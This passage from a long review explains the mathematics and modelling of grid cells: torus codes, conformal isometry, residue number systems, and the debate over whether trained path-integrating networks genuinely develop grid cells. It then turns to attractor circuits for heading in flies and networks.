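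Dorrell and colleagues prove this with the Peter–Weyl theorem, which splits representations of compact groups into irreps. Translations of an infinite plane don't form a compact group, so they treat the animal's surroundings as a small patch of a very large torus. Gao and colleagues instead divide each movement into tiny steps. A movement of length $r$ in direction $\theta$ then has the matrix $\exp(B(\theta)r)$, where $B(\theta)$ describes the effect of an infinitesimal movement in that direction. They assume $B$ is skew-symmetric, meaning flipping it across its diagonal reverses its sign. This makes every update a rotation and keeps the sum of the squared firing rates constant.

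### Three waves with two free angles

Each wave has an angle $k_j \cdot x$, so the states lie on a torus with at most $D$ angles. Two angles determine the rest if every wave vector is a sum of whole-number multiples of the same two vectors, but otherwise the torus needs more. Path integration alone therefore does not yield the two-angle torus that researchers have recorded in rats.

Three waves of equal spacing, with directions 120 degrees apart, do yield it. Their wave vectors add up to zero, so the third angle is always minus the sum of the other two. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the first two angles, a cell that weights the waves equally can have the firing rate

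$$r = \tfrac{3}{2} + \cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2).$$

The rate peaks at 4.5 where the crests of all three waves meet and falls to zero at its lowest points. The peaks form a hexagonal lattice, and stripes 52 centimetres apart give firing fields 60 centimetres apart. Shifting the pattern across the floor adds a constant to each of the two free angles, which together determine the third. A module can therefore contain cells with every possible shift while using only three sine and cosine pairs and two free angles.

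Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) found in *Hexagons all the way down* that three such cells in a module are enough to give every place within one repeat of the lattice its own pattern of activity. With six cells, the population's states can form a torus if the cells' shifts are well chosen, while earlier work suggested that about 20 cells are needed if the shifts are random. A population can therefore distinguish every place within one repeat without its states forming the expected torus.

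### Conformal isometry

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, argue that the group of updates is a torus, without assuming that updates are matrices. They take the set of states, and with it the group of updates, to be compact because firing rates are bounded. Any connected, compact, commutative group of smooth transformations is a torus.

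But a bounded set is compact only if it also contains its limit points. For example, two units could have activities $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the animal's coordinates and tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The update rule for each unit inverts the tanh, adds the step along that coordinate and applies tanh again. This rule meets Gao and colleagues' condition exactly, and every place has its own state, but the states fill a square without its edges rather than a torus. The code is useless far from the origin, where walking a metre hardly changes the activity, but ruling it out requires a further assumption about how the code represents distance.

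The usual choice is conformal isometry. For a small movement $\delta$, the activity must change by an amount that depends on the movement's length but not on its direction:

$$\lVert g(x + \delta) - g(x) \rVert \approx s\,\lVert \delta \rVert.$$

The factor $s$ may vary from place to place. If it is the same everywhere, the code is flat, like a sheet of paper bent without stretching. A torus can be flat in four dimensions, for example as the set of points $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha, \cos\beta, \sin\beta)$. The surface of a doughnut isn't flat, because the way around its outer edge is longer than the way around the hole.

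Gao and colleagues justify the condition by its effect on errors. If every neuron has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, and the animal decodes its position by finding the closest state in the code, the expected squared error is $2\tau^2/s^2$. With $s = 10$ per metre and $\tau = 0.5$, the typical error is about 7 centimetres. If the code barely changed with movement in one direction, the same noise could shift the decoded position far in that direction.

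A single wave fails the test, since moving along its stripes doesn't change the activity. For several waves of equal strength, the squared change in activity is proportional to $\sum_j (k_j \cdot \delta)^2$. With three waves 120 degrees apart, this sum is $\tfrac{3}{2}\lVert k \rVert^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$ in every direction, so they pass. Gao and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Two waves at right angles also pass, with a sum of $\lVert k \rVert^2 \lVert \delta \rVert^2$, and they produce a square lattice, so the condition doesn't determine whether the lattice is square or hexagonal.

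Individual cells have to sample the waves evenly as well. When Schøyen and colleagues adjusted the shifts of simulated grid cells to satisfy conformal isometry, they made no appreciable progress with fewer than seven cells. With seven, the error fell by twelve orders of magnitude, and the shifts settled at the corners and centre of a regular hexagon. They also found signs of conformal isometry in some recorded modules. The shifts in one of these modules resembled the hexagonal arrangement, which they treat as preliminary support.

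### What selects the hexagon

Gao and colleagues leave open whether their conditions imply hexagons. Xu, Gao and colleagues suspect that a hexagonal lattice fits better because it packs Fourier modes more densely, but they could not prove it. Both groups found hexagons in simulations.

Dorrell and colleagues give the most explicit account. They search all codes of the Fourier form above for the one that best separates the places an animal visits, subject to non-negative firing rates and a fixed total activity. A sum of waves is negative at some positions, so it needs an added constant, which uses up activity without helping to distinguish places. For the hexagonal cell above, the constant is 1.5, and 40 per cent of the cell's mean squared activity varies with position. Two waves at right angles need a constant of 2, and the share that varies with position falls to 20 per cent. Three waves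 with unrelated directions and spacings need a constant of 3, and the share falls to 14 per cent.

Harmonics, which are whole-number combinations of a cell's existing wave vectors, can lift the troughs of other lattices too, so this comparison is not decisive. Dorrell and colleagues add a preference for certain spacings. Waves much longer than the animal's range hardly vary within that range, and waves finer than the resolution the animal needs are wasted. The useful wave vectors lie in a ring between these limits, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most wave vectors into this ring. The argument is heuristic, though simulations support it, and it requires enough neurons. When they set the required resolution at a tenth of the animal's range, 64 neurons did not form a hexagonal module, but 100 did.

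The limit on the number of waves also explains why the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. A shifted lattice contains the same waves with different phases, so it needs no new irreps, whereas a rotated lattice does. Dorrell and Whittington report that models optimized only to code position well can produce hexagonal cells, but with orientations in two groups about 30 degrees apart. Experimenters do not see this in real modules. Adding path integration to the models gives the lattices the same orientation. This is some of the best evidence that path integration shapes the code, because shared orientations make it worse at simply identifying places, since every cell in the module responds the same way at two places separated by a lattice period.

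Xu, Song and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *The Principle of Isomorphism*, separate the torus from the hexagon more sharply. They reach the torus by two routes. One uses the algebra of path integration and, like Xu, Gao and colleagues, the classification of compact commutative groups. The other starts from distance and assumes that the states form a closed, flat surface without edges. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates the total curvature of such a surface to its Euler characteristic $\chi$, a number that depends only on topology:

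$$\int K\,dA = 2\pi\chi.$$

A flat surface has zero curvature $K$, so $\chi$ must be zero. Only the torus and the Klein bottle satisfy this. The Klein bottle has no consistent left and right, which leaves the torus.

Either route is sufficient, but both assume compactness, so neither would apply to the squashed code. Xu, Song and colleagues do not claim that the brain pursues path integration and distance as separate goals.

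Neither route alone produces hexagonal fields. In the network with a built-in torus, they appeared only at intermediate torus sizes, although the training always rewarded conformal isometry. Torus size is 1 minus the squared length of the average activity pattern. Because total activity is fixed at 1, this is the share of squared activity that varies with position, the same quantity reported as 40 per cent above. Conformal isometry constrains only distances, so it cannot determine the tuning of single cells.

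Other results suggest how a system could reach the right torus size. A version of the network that updated its position step by step developed hexagons without any control on torus size. According to Xu, Song and colleagues, the 2025 paper *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells*, by Dehong Xu, Ruiqi Gao and others, shows that conformal isometry can promote hexagons by making the torus as flat as possible.

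### Why several modules help

A single module has the same activity pattern at places one lattice step apart, but several modules with different spacings can together distinguish them. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* uses a model of a corridor divided into numbered positions. A module with period 3 has three cells, and the active one gives the remainder when the position is divided by 3.

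With modules of periods 3, 5 and 7, position 52 has the code (1, 2, 3), the remainders when 52 is divided by each period. One step forward adds 1 to each, giving (2, 3, 4) for position 53. The next step gives (0, 4, 5), because the first module wraps around to 0. If two positions share all three remainders, their difference is divisible by 3, 5 and 7, and therefore by 105. The modules distinguish 105 positions with 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 cells, while a code with one cell per position needs 105 cells.

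This is the Chinese remainder theorem, which requires periods with no common factors. Periods of 3, 6 and 9 use 18 cells but distinguish only 18 positions.

Burak, Brookings and Fiete, in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, proposed that grid cells use a scheme of this kind, known as a residue number system. Their example uses periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 to represent 1,007,760 positions with 80 cells, one per remainder. They returned to the proposal in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (2008). *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) builds on it to propose a general method of computing with distributed patterns of activity.

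Movement is easy to add in such a code because remainders have no carries, so each module can apply the step without information from the others. The matrix $W(d)$ therefore has a separate block for each module. In decimal notation, by contrast, going from 999 to 1,000 changes every digit because each digit passes a carry to the next.

The disadvantage is that a small error in one module can cause a large error in position. If the first remainder in (1, 2, 3) changes from 1 to 2, the code stands for position 17 instead of 52. Detecting the mistake requires other information, such as landmarks or the previous position.

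Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, instead propose a hierarchy in which coarse modules resolve the ambiguity of finer ones, so the code's range equals its largest period. If the code uses the fewest neurons for a given resolution, each module's spacing should be about 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one. Early measurements fell in that range, but according to Dorrell and Whittington it is unclear whether real modules have a constant ratio. Each module can have the same waves and torus under either proposal, so observing them doesn't show whether the brain has the enormous range of a residue code.

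Dorrell and colleagues' optimisation also produced several modules, three in one simulation of 64 neurons. Each cell needs waves related by simple ratios to avoid negative firing rates, but the population as a whole benefits from unrelated waves, because fewer places are then confused with one another. Separate modules make it possible to meet both requirements. The same reasoning predicts that neighbouring modules should be rotated relative to each other by about 4 degrees, and a rough comparison with published recordings was consistent with this.

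### When the result is trivial

If the corridor were a ring of 105 places, each with its own cell, the code would carry a representation of the group, just as a grid code does. But like the clock's list of twelve slots, it would contain every irrep, which here means the constant and 52 sine and cosine pairs.

Matrices can update even a disorderly code. If each of the 105 places is assigned a random pattern across 105 or more neurons, the patterns will almost certainly be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix can map linearly independent patterns to any chosen patterns, so it can map each place's pattern to that of the next place. If a code in a brain or a trained network had at least as many dimensions as there were places, finding matrices that correctly update it wouldn't show anything about how the code is organised.

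The finding becomes informative when the code has fewer dimensions than there are positions. The patterns are then linearly dependent, and only special codes preserve those dependencies under every shift. The modules with periods 3, 5 and 7 form one such code. Together they contain the constant and six of the 52 pairs: one from the first module, two from the second and three from the third. Evidence of this kind has to show that a system uses few of the available irreps, and which ones. The algebra alone does not predict which irreps a system uses. In a trained network, that depends on the learning process.

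Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that with infinitely many neurons their constraint on frequencies becomes "relatively vacuous". On a ring, their theory favours cells with a single peak, as head-direction cells have. The ring in head-direction activity is therefore much weaker evidence for a special selection of irreps than the torus in grid-cell activity. Unlike heading, the floor of a box is not periodic, and a population with one firing field per cell would map it to a sheet with edges, so the periodicity in grid-cell activity comes from the code.

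To find out when grid codes are worth having, Dorrell and Whittington optimised non-negative codes for position under several conditions. When there were more neurons than positions, the best code was always one field per cell, even if the code also had to support path integration. When neurons were scarce, the result depended on whether the code had to support path integration and on how they scored it. A linear score keeps rewarding a code for separating the representations of places that it already distinguishes well. A nonlinear score stops doing so once the representations are far enough apart, and so favours codes in which each place has its own combination of active cells.

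| Score | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One field per cell | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Several irregular fields per cell | Several grid modules |

Grid cells are therefore the best solution only under particular conditions, and path integration alone doesn't produce them. Whether neurons are scarce depends on how much ground the animal has to cover. Dorrell and Whittington estimate that a rat has tens of thousands of grid cells. Assigning one cell to each 10-centimetre square would take only 225 cells in the 1.5-metre box that Gardner and colleagues used, but a million in a field 100 metres on each side. If scarcity explains the grid code, the relevant space is the animal's natural range, not the laboratory box.

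## Experiments that train networks to navigate

Optimising a code directly shows which code would be best, but not whether a learning system would find it. To test that, researchers train recurrent neural networks to path-integrate and then look for grid cells among the units. A recurrent network receives its own previous activity as input at every time step, so it can keep a running estimate of position. Most of these networks learn the task well. Whether they also develop grid cells depends mainly on the form of the position output they are trained to produce. Since 2022, two groups have argued in print over whether choosing a form that yields grid cells amounts to building them in.

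### The first trained path integrators

In a typical experiment, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network receives the animal's velocity at each step and outputs an estimate of the animal's position, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The researchers average each unit's activity in each small patch of floor to produce a firing map like those used for neurons. A grid score measures the map's six-fold symmetry, so a hexagonal lattice scores high. A 90-degree version of the score is high for square lattices.

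Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei (2018) trained networks to output an animal's two coordinates. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the units used the tanh function, so their activity could be negative or positive. Some units developed grid patterns of activity and others developed stripes. In a square arena the grids were square, unlike those of rodents.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues published a more elaborate model in *Nature*. Its recurrent part was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. The model had to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Real place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire at one or a few places. The model also had a layer of units between the LSTM and the output, with no recurrent connections among them. During training, dropout silenced a random half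 of these units at each step. Some of the units had activity maps that resembled hexagonal grids, and Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like codes "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared Banino's units with smoothed random noise. Assigning a random number to every patch of floor and then smoothing away the fine detail produces a map of blobs with fairly even spacing, and a few of many such maps look hexagonal by chance. Banino's units did not have higher grid scores than these maps. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the researchers removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk past the boundary, the hidden units usually froze at their boundary values, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a way that depends on position.

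In Sorscher and colleagues' own, simpler network, one layer of recurrently connected units received velocity and drove the simulated place cells directly. They replaced tanh with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero, and added weight decay, a penalty on large recurrent weights. With ReLU, many units developed regular hexagonal maps, and average grid scores were higher than with tanh at every strength of weight decay. Weight decay helped the network keep path-integrating beyond the walls, up to the strength at which training failed.

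The shape of the simulated place cells also affected which patterns the networks learned. Sorscher and colleagues tried three architectures: a version of Banino's network, their own network, and a single-layer feedforward network that receives place-cell activity instead of velocity and doesn't path-integrate. With broad place cells, all three learned square grids. With centre-surround place cells, whose activity is high near a preferred spot and below baseline in a ring around it, they learned irregular patterns. Hexagons appeared when the researchers combined centre-surround place cells with non-negative activity or, in the feedforward network, non-negative connections.

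They then searched the trained recurrent network for patterns of activity that stay stable for a long time. These patterns produced the four long bars characteristic of a torus, as the recordings by Gardner and colleagues had, although nobody had wired a torus into the network. As the animal crossed the arena, the combined activity of all 4,096 units returned only approximately to earlier states, because many units had irregular maps. The activity of units with high grid scores returned much more closely. Gardner and colleagues had selected grid cells before they looked for a torus, so their results are best compared with those from the units with high grid scores.

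### How the target selects a frequency band

The explanation for hexagons in these networks concerns the place-cell targets. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues set it out in 2019, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, and developed it in the later paper. They consider a single hidden unit with firing map $g$, which has to help reconstruct the place cells through one layer of weights. With the best weights, the unit's problem is

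$$\min_g \; \lVert P - g g^{\mathsf T} P \rVert^2 + \sigma(g) \quad \text{subject to } g^{\mathsf T} g = 1,$$

where $P$ lists the activity of every place cell at every location and $\sigma(g)$ is a cost for negative activity.

The first term is smallest when $g$ captures as much of the place cells' variation as possible. If the place cells cover the floor evenly and the arena has no special edges, the candidate maps are Fourier modes, and the best ones are those with the most power in the targets. For a Gaussian bump, the strength of a mode falls steadily with its frequency, so the strongest mode is a constant with no spatial pattern. Subtracting a wider bump of equal volume changes this. The strength becomes

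$$\tilde p(k) \propto e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2},$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the width of the centre, $\sigma_I$ is the width of the surround, and $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the spacing of the wave's stripes. This is zero at $k = 0$, rises to a peak and falls again. With a centre of 12 centimetres and a surround twice as wide, the peak is at stripes about 78 centimetres apart. The bumps are round, so all directions do equally well, and the favoured wave vectors form a ring.

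In a finite arena, the theory allows only waves that fit a whole number of times along each side. Broad targets give a small ring that passes near only a few allowed waves, mostly parallel to the walls, and these combine into square grids. A larger ring passes near many allowed waves, which the units can mix in any proportion without losing accuracy, so the maps are irregular. Sorscher and colleagues use this to explain Cueva and Wei's square grids and Banino's irregular ones.

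The penalty for negative activity distinguishes between equally accurate mixtures because, to leading order, it adds a term that depends on the average of $g^3$ over the floor. A product of three waves averages to zero unless their wave vectors add up to zero, and three vectors of equal length that add up to zero form an equilateral triangle. The hexagonal cell described earlier consists of three such waves and needs only a small added constant to stay non-negative.

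The derivation doesn't use velocity, which is consistent with the finding that a feedforward network also learns hexagons. Hexagonal maps in a trained path integrator are therefore not evidence that path integration produced them. Path integration does give the lattices a common orientation, as in the optimised codes described earlier.

### Whether the researchers built the grids in

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often path integration yields grid cells. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, random seed and position target, concentrating on settings close to those that had already produced grids. Most networks passed the path-integration test, which required a position error under 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8, the criterion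 for possible grid cells.

Networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells developed no grid cells. Lattices appeared only with a particular centre-surround target. This comparison between targets is more informative than the overall proportion, which means little because it depends on how many settings of each kind the researchers chose to run.

Earlier papers had described this target as a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code computed a difference of softmaxes. A softmax divides each value by the total over all place cells, so the narrow and wide bumps have the same volume and the constant mode cancels. With equal heights, the wide negative bump has more volume than the narrow positive one, so the constant mode dominates, and networks trained on these targets developed no grids.

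Changing the relative heights of the two Gaussians can restore the favoured band of frequencies. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched densely within the range where the theory predicts grids, only one run in 1,086 had better grid scores than the softmax target gave. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly. A suitable band therefore seems necessary in these networks but is far from sufficient.

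Giving the softmax targets a range of widths and, in many cases, several firing fields made them more like real place cells. Networks trained on these targets path-integrated as accurately as before but did not develop grid cells. In networks that did have grids, the width of the target determined the lattice spacing, so the spacing was not a prediction about brains. Almost all of the networks with grids had only one grid module.

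Sorscher, Mel and others replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and answered that their theory already contained the new results. That theory does imply that a target without a suitable frequency band shouldn't produce grids. Sorscher's group also reported that the softmax target worked for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and they released code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

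Schaeffer and colleagues dispute each of these points in their rejoinder. They found that the new code used an LSTM with 50 per cent dropout, much like Banino's model, and produced square lattices. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without harming path integration. Grids were still highly sensitive to the width of the softmax target, which they varied from 8 to 20 centimetres, even in networks as large as those in the reply. With ReLU units, the default settings produced both square and hexagonal lattices, although non-negativity should favour hexagons according to the theory. Too little training can't explain the square lattices, because they trained these networks 20 times longer than Sorscher and colleagues had.

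The mismatch probably arises partly because the theory treats a unit's activity as a function of position from the start. A network with random initial weights has to learn to path-integrate before the same place reliably produces the same activity, and the theory doesn't describe that learning. The theory also assumes that the maps of different units are orthogonal, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

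Fully explaining the networks would not show whether the brain has such targets. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, examined recordings of place cells from 320 sessions. The theory requires the similarity between the population's activity at two places to depend only on the displacement between them. The real populations differed significantly from artificial ones built to have this property, and in example sessions the main patterns of variation were not periodic. This result doesn't show how far a population can depart from the property and still produce grids, but the networks with varied place cells suggest that it can't depart very far.

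The centre-surround shape has little support either. Place cells' spikes don't show it, and Sorscher and colleagues suggested it might be present in the input below the threshold for firing. Schaeffer and colleagues collected published measurements of the voltage inside place cells and saw no such shape around the firing fields. It could still exist in the part of the input that comes from grid cells, as it does in the trained networks, where grid-like units excite place cells near the current position and inhibit their neighbours. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no technique that could test this.

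The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. In their summary, Sorscher and colleagues call both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs essential, but in their highlights they attribute hexagonal grids to path integration with non-negative firing and don't mention the outputs. The criticism seems right on this point. Dorrell and Whittington consider the sensitivity to settings less damaging, since a brain could have the required settings. They think the lack of evidence for centre-surround place cells is a bigger problem for the account.

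### From a trained network to the brain's task

The argument of *No Free Lunch* extends to other trained models of the brain. Different objectives can have the same solution, and a feedforward network can learn hexagonal patterns without path-integrating, so finding grid cells in a network doesn't identify the objective that shaped the brain. A single objective can also have many solutions, since thousands of networks path-integrate accurately without grids. A training experiment can show that a combination of task, target, constraints and learning method is enough to produce a code, at least for some random seeds, but not that evolution or development placed the same pressures on the brain.

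The sweeps show that path integration is not enough to produce grid-like units under the conditions tested, but it may still contribute. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks that navigate by vision and even in feedforward networks with non-spatial tasks. They take this as support for grid coding as an effective code in both brains and machines. But if grid-like units appear in networks with no position to track, finding them in a path integrator is weaker evidence that path integration produced them, and the comparison with smoothed noise becomes more important.

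Researchers have also compared whole populations by regression, where they predict each neuron's firing map from a weighted sum of the network units' maps. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) found that path-integrating networks predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons almost as well as data from other mice did. This is puzzling if the networks contain few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the score partly reflects how many independent patterns a network offers for the regression to mix. They measured this with the effective dimensionality,

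$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2},$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the variance along the $r$-th principal direction of the maps. Ten directions with equal variance give $D = 10$, and one dominant direction gives a value near 1.

Networks with a higher $D$ had higher published scores. Two other groups found a similar relationship in models of macaque vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the correlation is not strong evidence, but it means a high regression score alone can't show that a network and a brain share a code, let alone a mechanism.

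### Several modules without place-cell targets

After criticising the earlier models, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). They trained a recurrent network that receives velocities and never has to output a position. Each batch of training data contains one random sequence of velocities shuffled into different orders. Shifts of the plane commute, so the shuffled walks all end at the same place. The training rewards the network for reaching the same state at the end of each walk, which is the consistency condition from the mathematical argument.

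Further loss terms push apart the states for different places, limit how much of the available activity the code uses, and encourage conformal isometry. Activity is non-negative and has a fixed total. With these terms and constraints, the network developed several modules of grid cells, and the lattices within each module had the same orientation.

The objection about place-cell targets doesn't apply to this result, which uses none. The charge of hindsight still partly applies, because the group drew up its list of promising pressures in *No Free Lunch* from the known strengths of the grid code, such as its large range and its capacity for correcting errors. The terms may also favour certain frequencies. Dorrell and Whittington show that a conformal-isometry term, as used in a related model, penalises both very low and very high frequencies, and so acts as a band filter much like a centre-surround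 target. This may be why Xu, Gao and colleagues obtained lattices from Gaussian targets only when they added such a term. Still, preserving local distances is a more general aim than reproducing a place cell with a carefully tuned surround.

Dorrell and Whittington judge all these models by four properties of real grid cells: hexagonal firing fields, shifted but not rotated copies of one lattice within each module, several modules, and conjunctive cells, which respond to a lattice of positions only when the animal faces a particular direction. They assess the main kinds of model as follows.

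| Pressures on the code | Hexagonal fields | Shifted copies | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding position, with a favoured frequency band | Yes | No | Not reliably | No |
| Coding position and path integration, linear score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coding position and path integration, nonlinear score | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference between the last two rows matches their map of optimal codes, in which only a nonlinear score favours several modules. Sorscher and colleagues' networks reconstruct place cells through a single layer of weights, which amounts to a linear score, so a single module is expected. The self-supervised network uses a nonlinear score of the same form as the one Dorrell and colleagues had proposed. Some other trained models contain several modules, but only because the researchers divided the units into modules in advance. Because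 no grid modules appear on the map when path integration isn't required, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position only among codes that can path-integrate.

None of the models reproduces the conjunctive cells, which combine position with movement. The self-supervised network can't, because it uses a different matrix of recurrent weights for each velocity, so no cell has to combine the two. Networks with ordinary recurrent updates could develop conjunctive cells, but appear to use band cells to move their state instead. Trained networks can therefore match the tuning and topology of grid cells while using a different mechanism from the brain's.

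### Grid and place fields from a single objective

Most of these models assume place cells to explain grid cells, and other models do the reverse. The brain regions containing these cells connect in both directions, so neither assumption explains how the system starts. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which both cell types would arise together.

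The first attempt combined existing models. One part of a network received noisy, incomplete sensory observations and learned to predict the next one, a task that tends to produce place-like units. A second part received velocity and was connected to the first in both directions. If grid cells arise from predicting place cells, the place-like units in the first part should have been able to replace the hand-made targets. They did appear, but the second part developed only irregular stripes and fields with several peaks, with no hexagonal pattern. This agrees with the earlier finding that grids depend on particular targets, since place-like units that arise from sensory learning need not have the surround that the theory requires.

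Wang and colleagues then trained a single population of 2,048 units, again to predict the next observation. Half of the units received sensory observations along with the animal's speed and change of heading, and the other half received input only from units in the network. They also imposed Dale's law, which states that each neuron either excites all of its targets or inhibits all of them, and made 80 per cent of the units excitatory.

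The trained network had 58 grid-like units, mostly in the half without external input, and 307 place-like units. Across ten random seeds, the number of grid-like units varied much more (30.0 ± 19.2) than the number of place-like units (299.4 ± 4.9). The threshold for a grid-like unit was a score of 0.3, much lower than the 0.8 that Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete used. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the number of grid-like units in the main network from 58 to 542. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to lattices that bend near the walls, but scores this low are hard to interpret without knowing how often smoothed noise would reach them.

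They used the lower threshold when testing 1,000 combinations of noise level, activity decay rate and the fraction of the observation hidden from the network. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common with high noise and did not appear when too much of the observation was hidden, so the two types emerge together over a wide range of settings but not all of them.

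Removing Dale's law from the model reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. When each unit could learn a constant offset to its input, which can suppress activity without inhibitory connections, none met the standard criterion. Removing the motion signal, however, left both types of unit in place. Consecutive observations change smoothly along a path, so the network can infer movement from them. Grid-like units therefore do not require an explicit velocity input, which nearly all earlier models relied on, though the network may still be adding up inferred movements.

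The model reproduces several observations that aren't part of its training objective. Grid maps break up in a maze of narrow corridors, and two separate lattices merge after the wall between two rooms is removed. In a three-dimensional space, the grid-like units have locally ordered fields without a global lattice, as Ginosar and colleagues found in bats. But the network has only one module, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a second module might require more layers or an extra pressure towards efficiency.

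Place-like maps also appear before grid-like maps during training, as they do in young rodents. This comparison covers only the firing maps of single cells. Guardamagna and colleagues found tori in rat pups too young to explore, and a network that learns its grids by predicting what it will sense along a path doesn't explain them.

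## Lesions, wiring and ablation in brains and trained networks

Different circuits can produce similar codes, so comparing mechanisms requires evidence from wiring and interventions as well as recordings. The fly brain and a trained network use much the same circuit to track heading, but brains and trained networks seem to track position differently. Trained networks path-integrate almost as well without their most hexagonal units, whereas mice with disrupted grid cells find their way home less often.

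### How a circuit moves its bump of activity

The head-direction cells of a ring attractor, or compass cells, hold a bump of activity that stays in place until something pushes it. Two further rings of cells, called shifters, can push it. One ring is more active during clockwise turns and the other during anticlockwise turns. Each shifter receives input from compass cells that share its preferred heading and connects back to compass cells slightly further round in its ring's preferred turning direction. When the head is still, the two rings push equally hard and the bump doesn't move. During a clockwise turn, the clockwise shifters push harder and the bump moves clockwise until the turn ends.

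A simplified calculation shows why this adds up turns correctly. Let $f(\theta - \phi)$ be the activity of the compass cell that prefers heading $\theta$ when the bump is at $\phi$. Let $\delta$ be the offset of the return connections, and let $v$ be the turning speed on a scale from −1 to 1. If the two rings return copies of the bump with strengths $(1+v)/2$ and $(1-v)/2$, then for a small offset the compass cells receive

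$$\tfrac{1+v}{2}\, f(\theta - \phi - \delta) + \tfrac{1-v}{2}\, f(\theta - \phi + \delta) \approx f(\theta - \phi - v\delta).$$

This is the original bump moved by $v\delta$. With an offset of 10 degrees and $v = 0.3$, it moves 3 degrees. The movement doesn't depend on $\phi$, so a turn has the same effect from every heading, as a group action requires. The shifters multiply the heading signal by the turning speed. This multiplication is the nonlinear mixing of inputs that Marchetti and colleagues proved necessary.

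*Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) applies the same principle to position. Its model neurons form a sheet, and each one inhibits a surrounding ring of neighbours while a uniform input excites them all. If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity becomes unstable and breaks up into blobs on a hexagonal lattice. Every patch of the sheet contains neurons for all directions of movement. Each neuron receives input from head-direction cells tuned to its direction, which fire more at higher speeds. Its outgoing connections are centred a few neurons along in that direction. When the rat runs east, the neurons that prefer east receive the most input and the lattice moves across the sheet. Each neuron fires whenever a blob passes over it, so the places where it fires form a hexagonal lattice on the floor.

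A network of 16,384 neurons, driven by the recorded movements of a rat, tracked position with an error below 15 centimetres, less than a third of the lattice spacing, over about 260 metres and 20 minutes. Networks of plausible sizes with noisy spiking could integrate movement for at most 10 to 100 metres. Even the lower figure exceeds the foraging paths of 1 to 3 metres after which rats are known to head straight home without external cues.

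The opposite edges of that sheet were joined to make a torus. Sheets with free edges could perform just as well, but only after careful tuning, because small distortions near an edge could make the whole pattern rotate.

### The fly's compass and a trained counterpart

In the fruit fly, the compass neurons occupy the ellipsoid body and the shifters occupy the protocerebral bridge, with one side of the bridge for each direction of turning. In 2017 Kim and colleagues imaged the compass neurons, perturbed them with light, and inferred local excitation with long-range inhibition. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) caution in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* that this describes the neurons' net influence on each other, which may pass through intermediate cells. Also in 2017, Green and colleagues found that inhibiting the shifters impaired the updating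 of heading. Electron-microscope wiring diagrams, or connectomes, have since traced the loop between compass neurons and shifters, including the offset.

Cueva and colleagues tested whether training alone would produce such a circuit. Their recurrent network had 100 units with random initial connections. It received the starting heading, then one number for turning speed every 25 milliseconds, and had to output the sine and cosine of the current heading. Training also penalised high firing rates, but nothing in the task required shifters.

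The 88 units that remained active fell into three classes: compass units, clockwise shifters and anticlockwise shifters. Compass units excited others with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Clockwise shifters excited compass units slightly clockwise of their own preferred heading and inhibited those on the other side. The researchers then cut each class's outgoing connections while the network was running.

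| Class with connections cut | Effect with the head still | Effect during a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Compass units | Bump disappears and the heading is lost | Not tested |
| Clockwise shifters | Bump drifts anticlockwise | Clockwise tracking fails; anticlockwise tracking runs too fast |
| Anticlockwise shifters | Bump drifts clockwise | The reverse |
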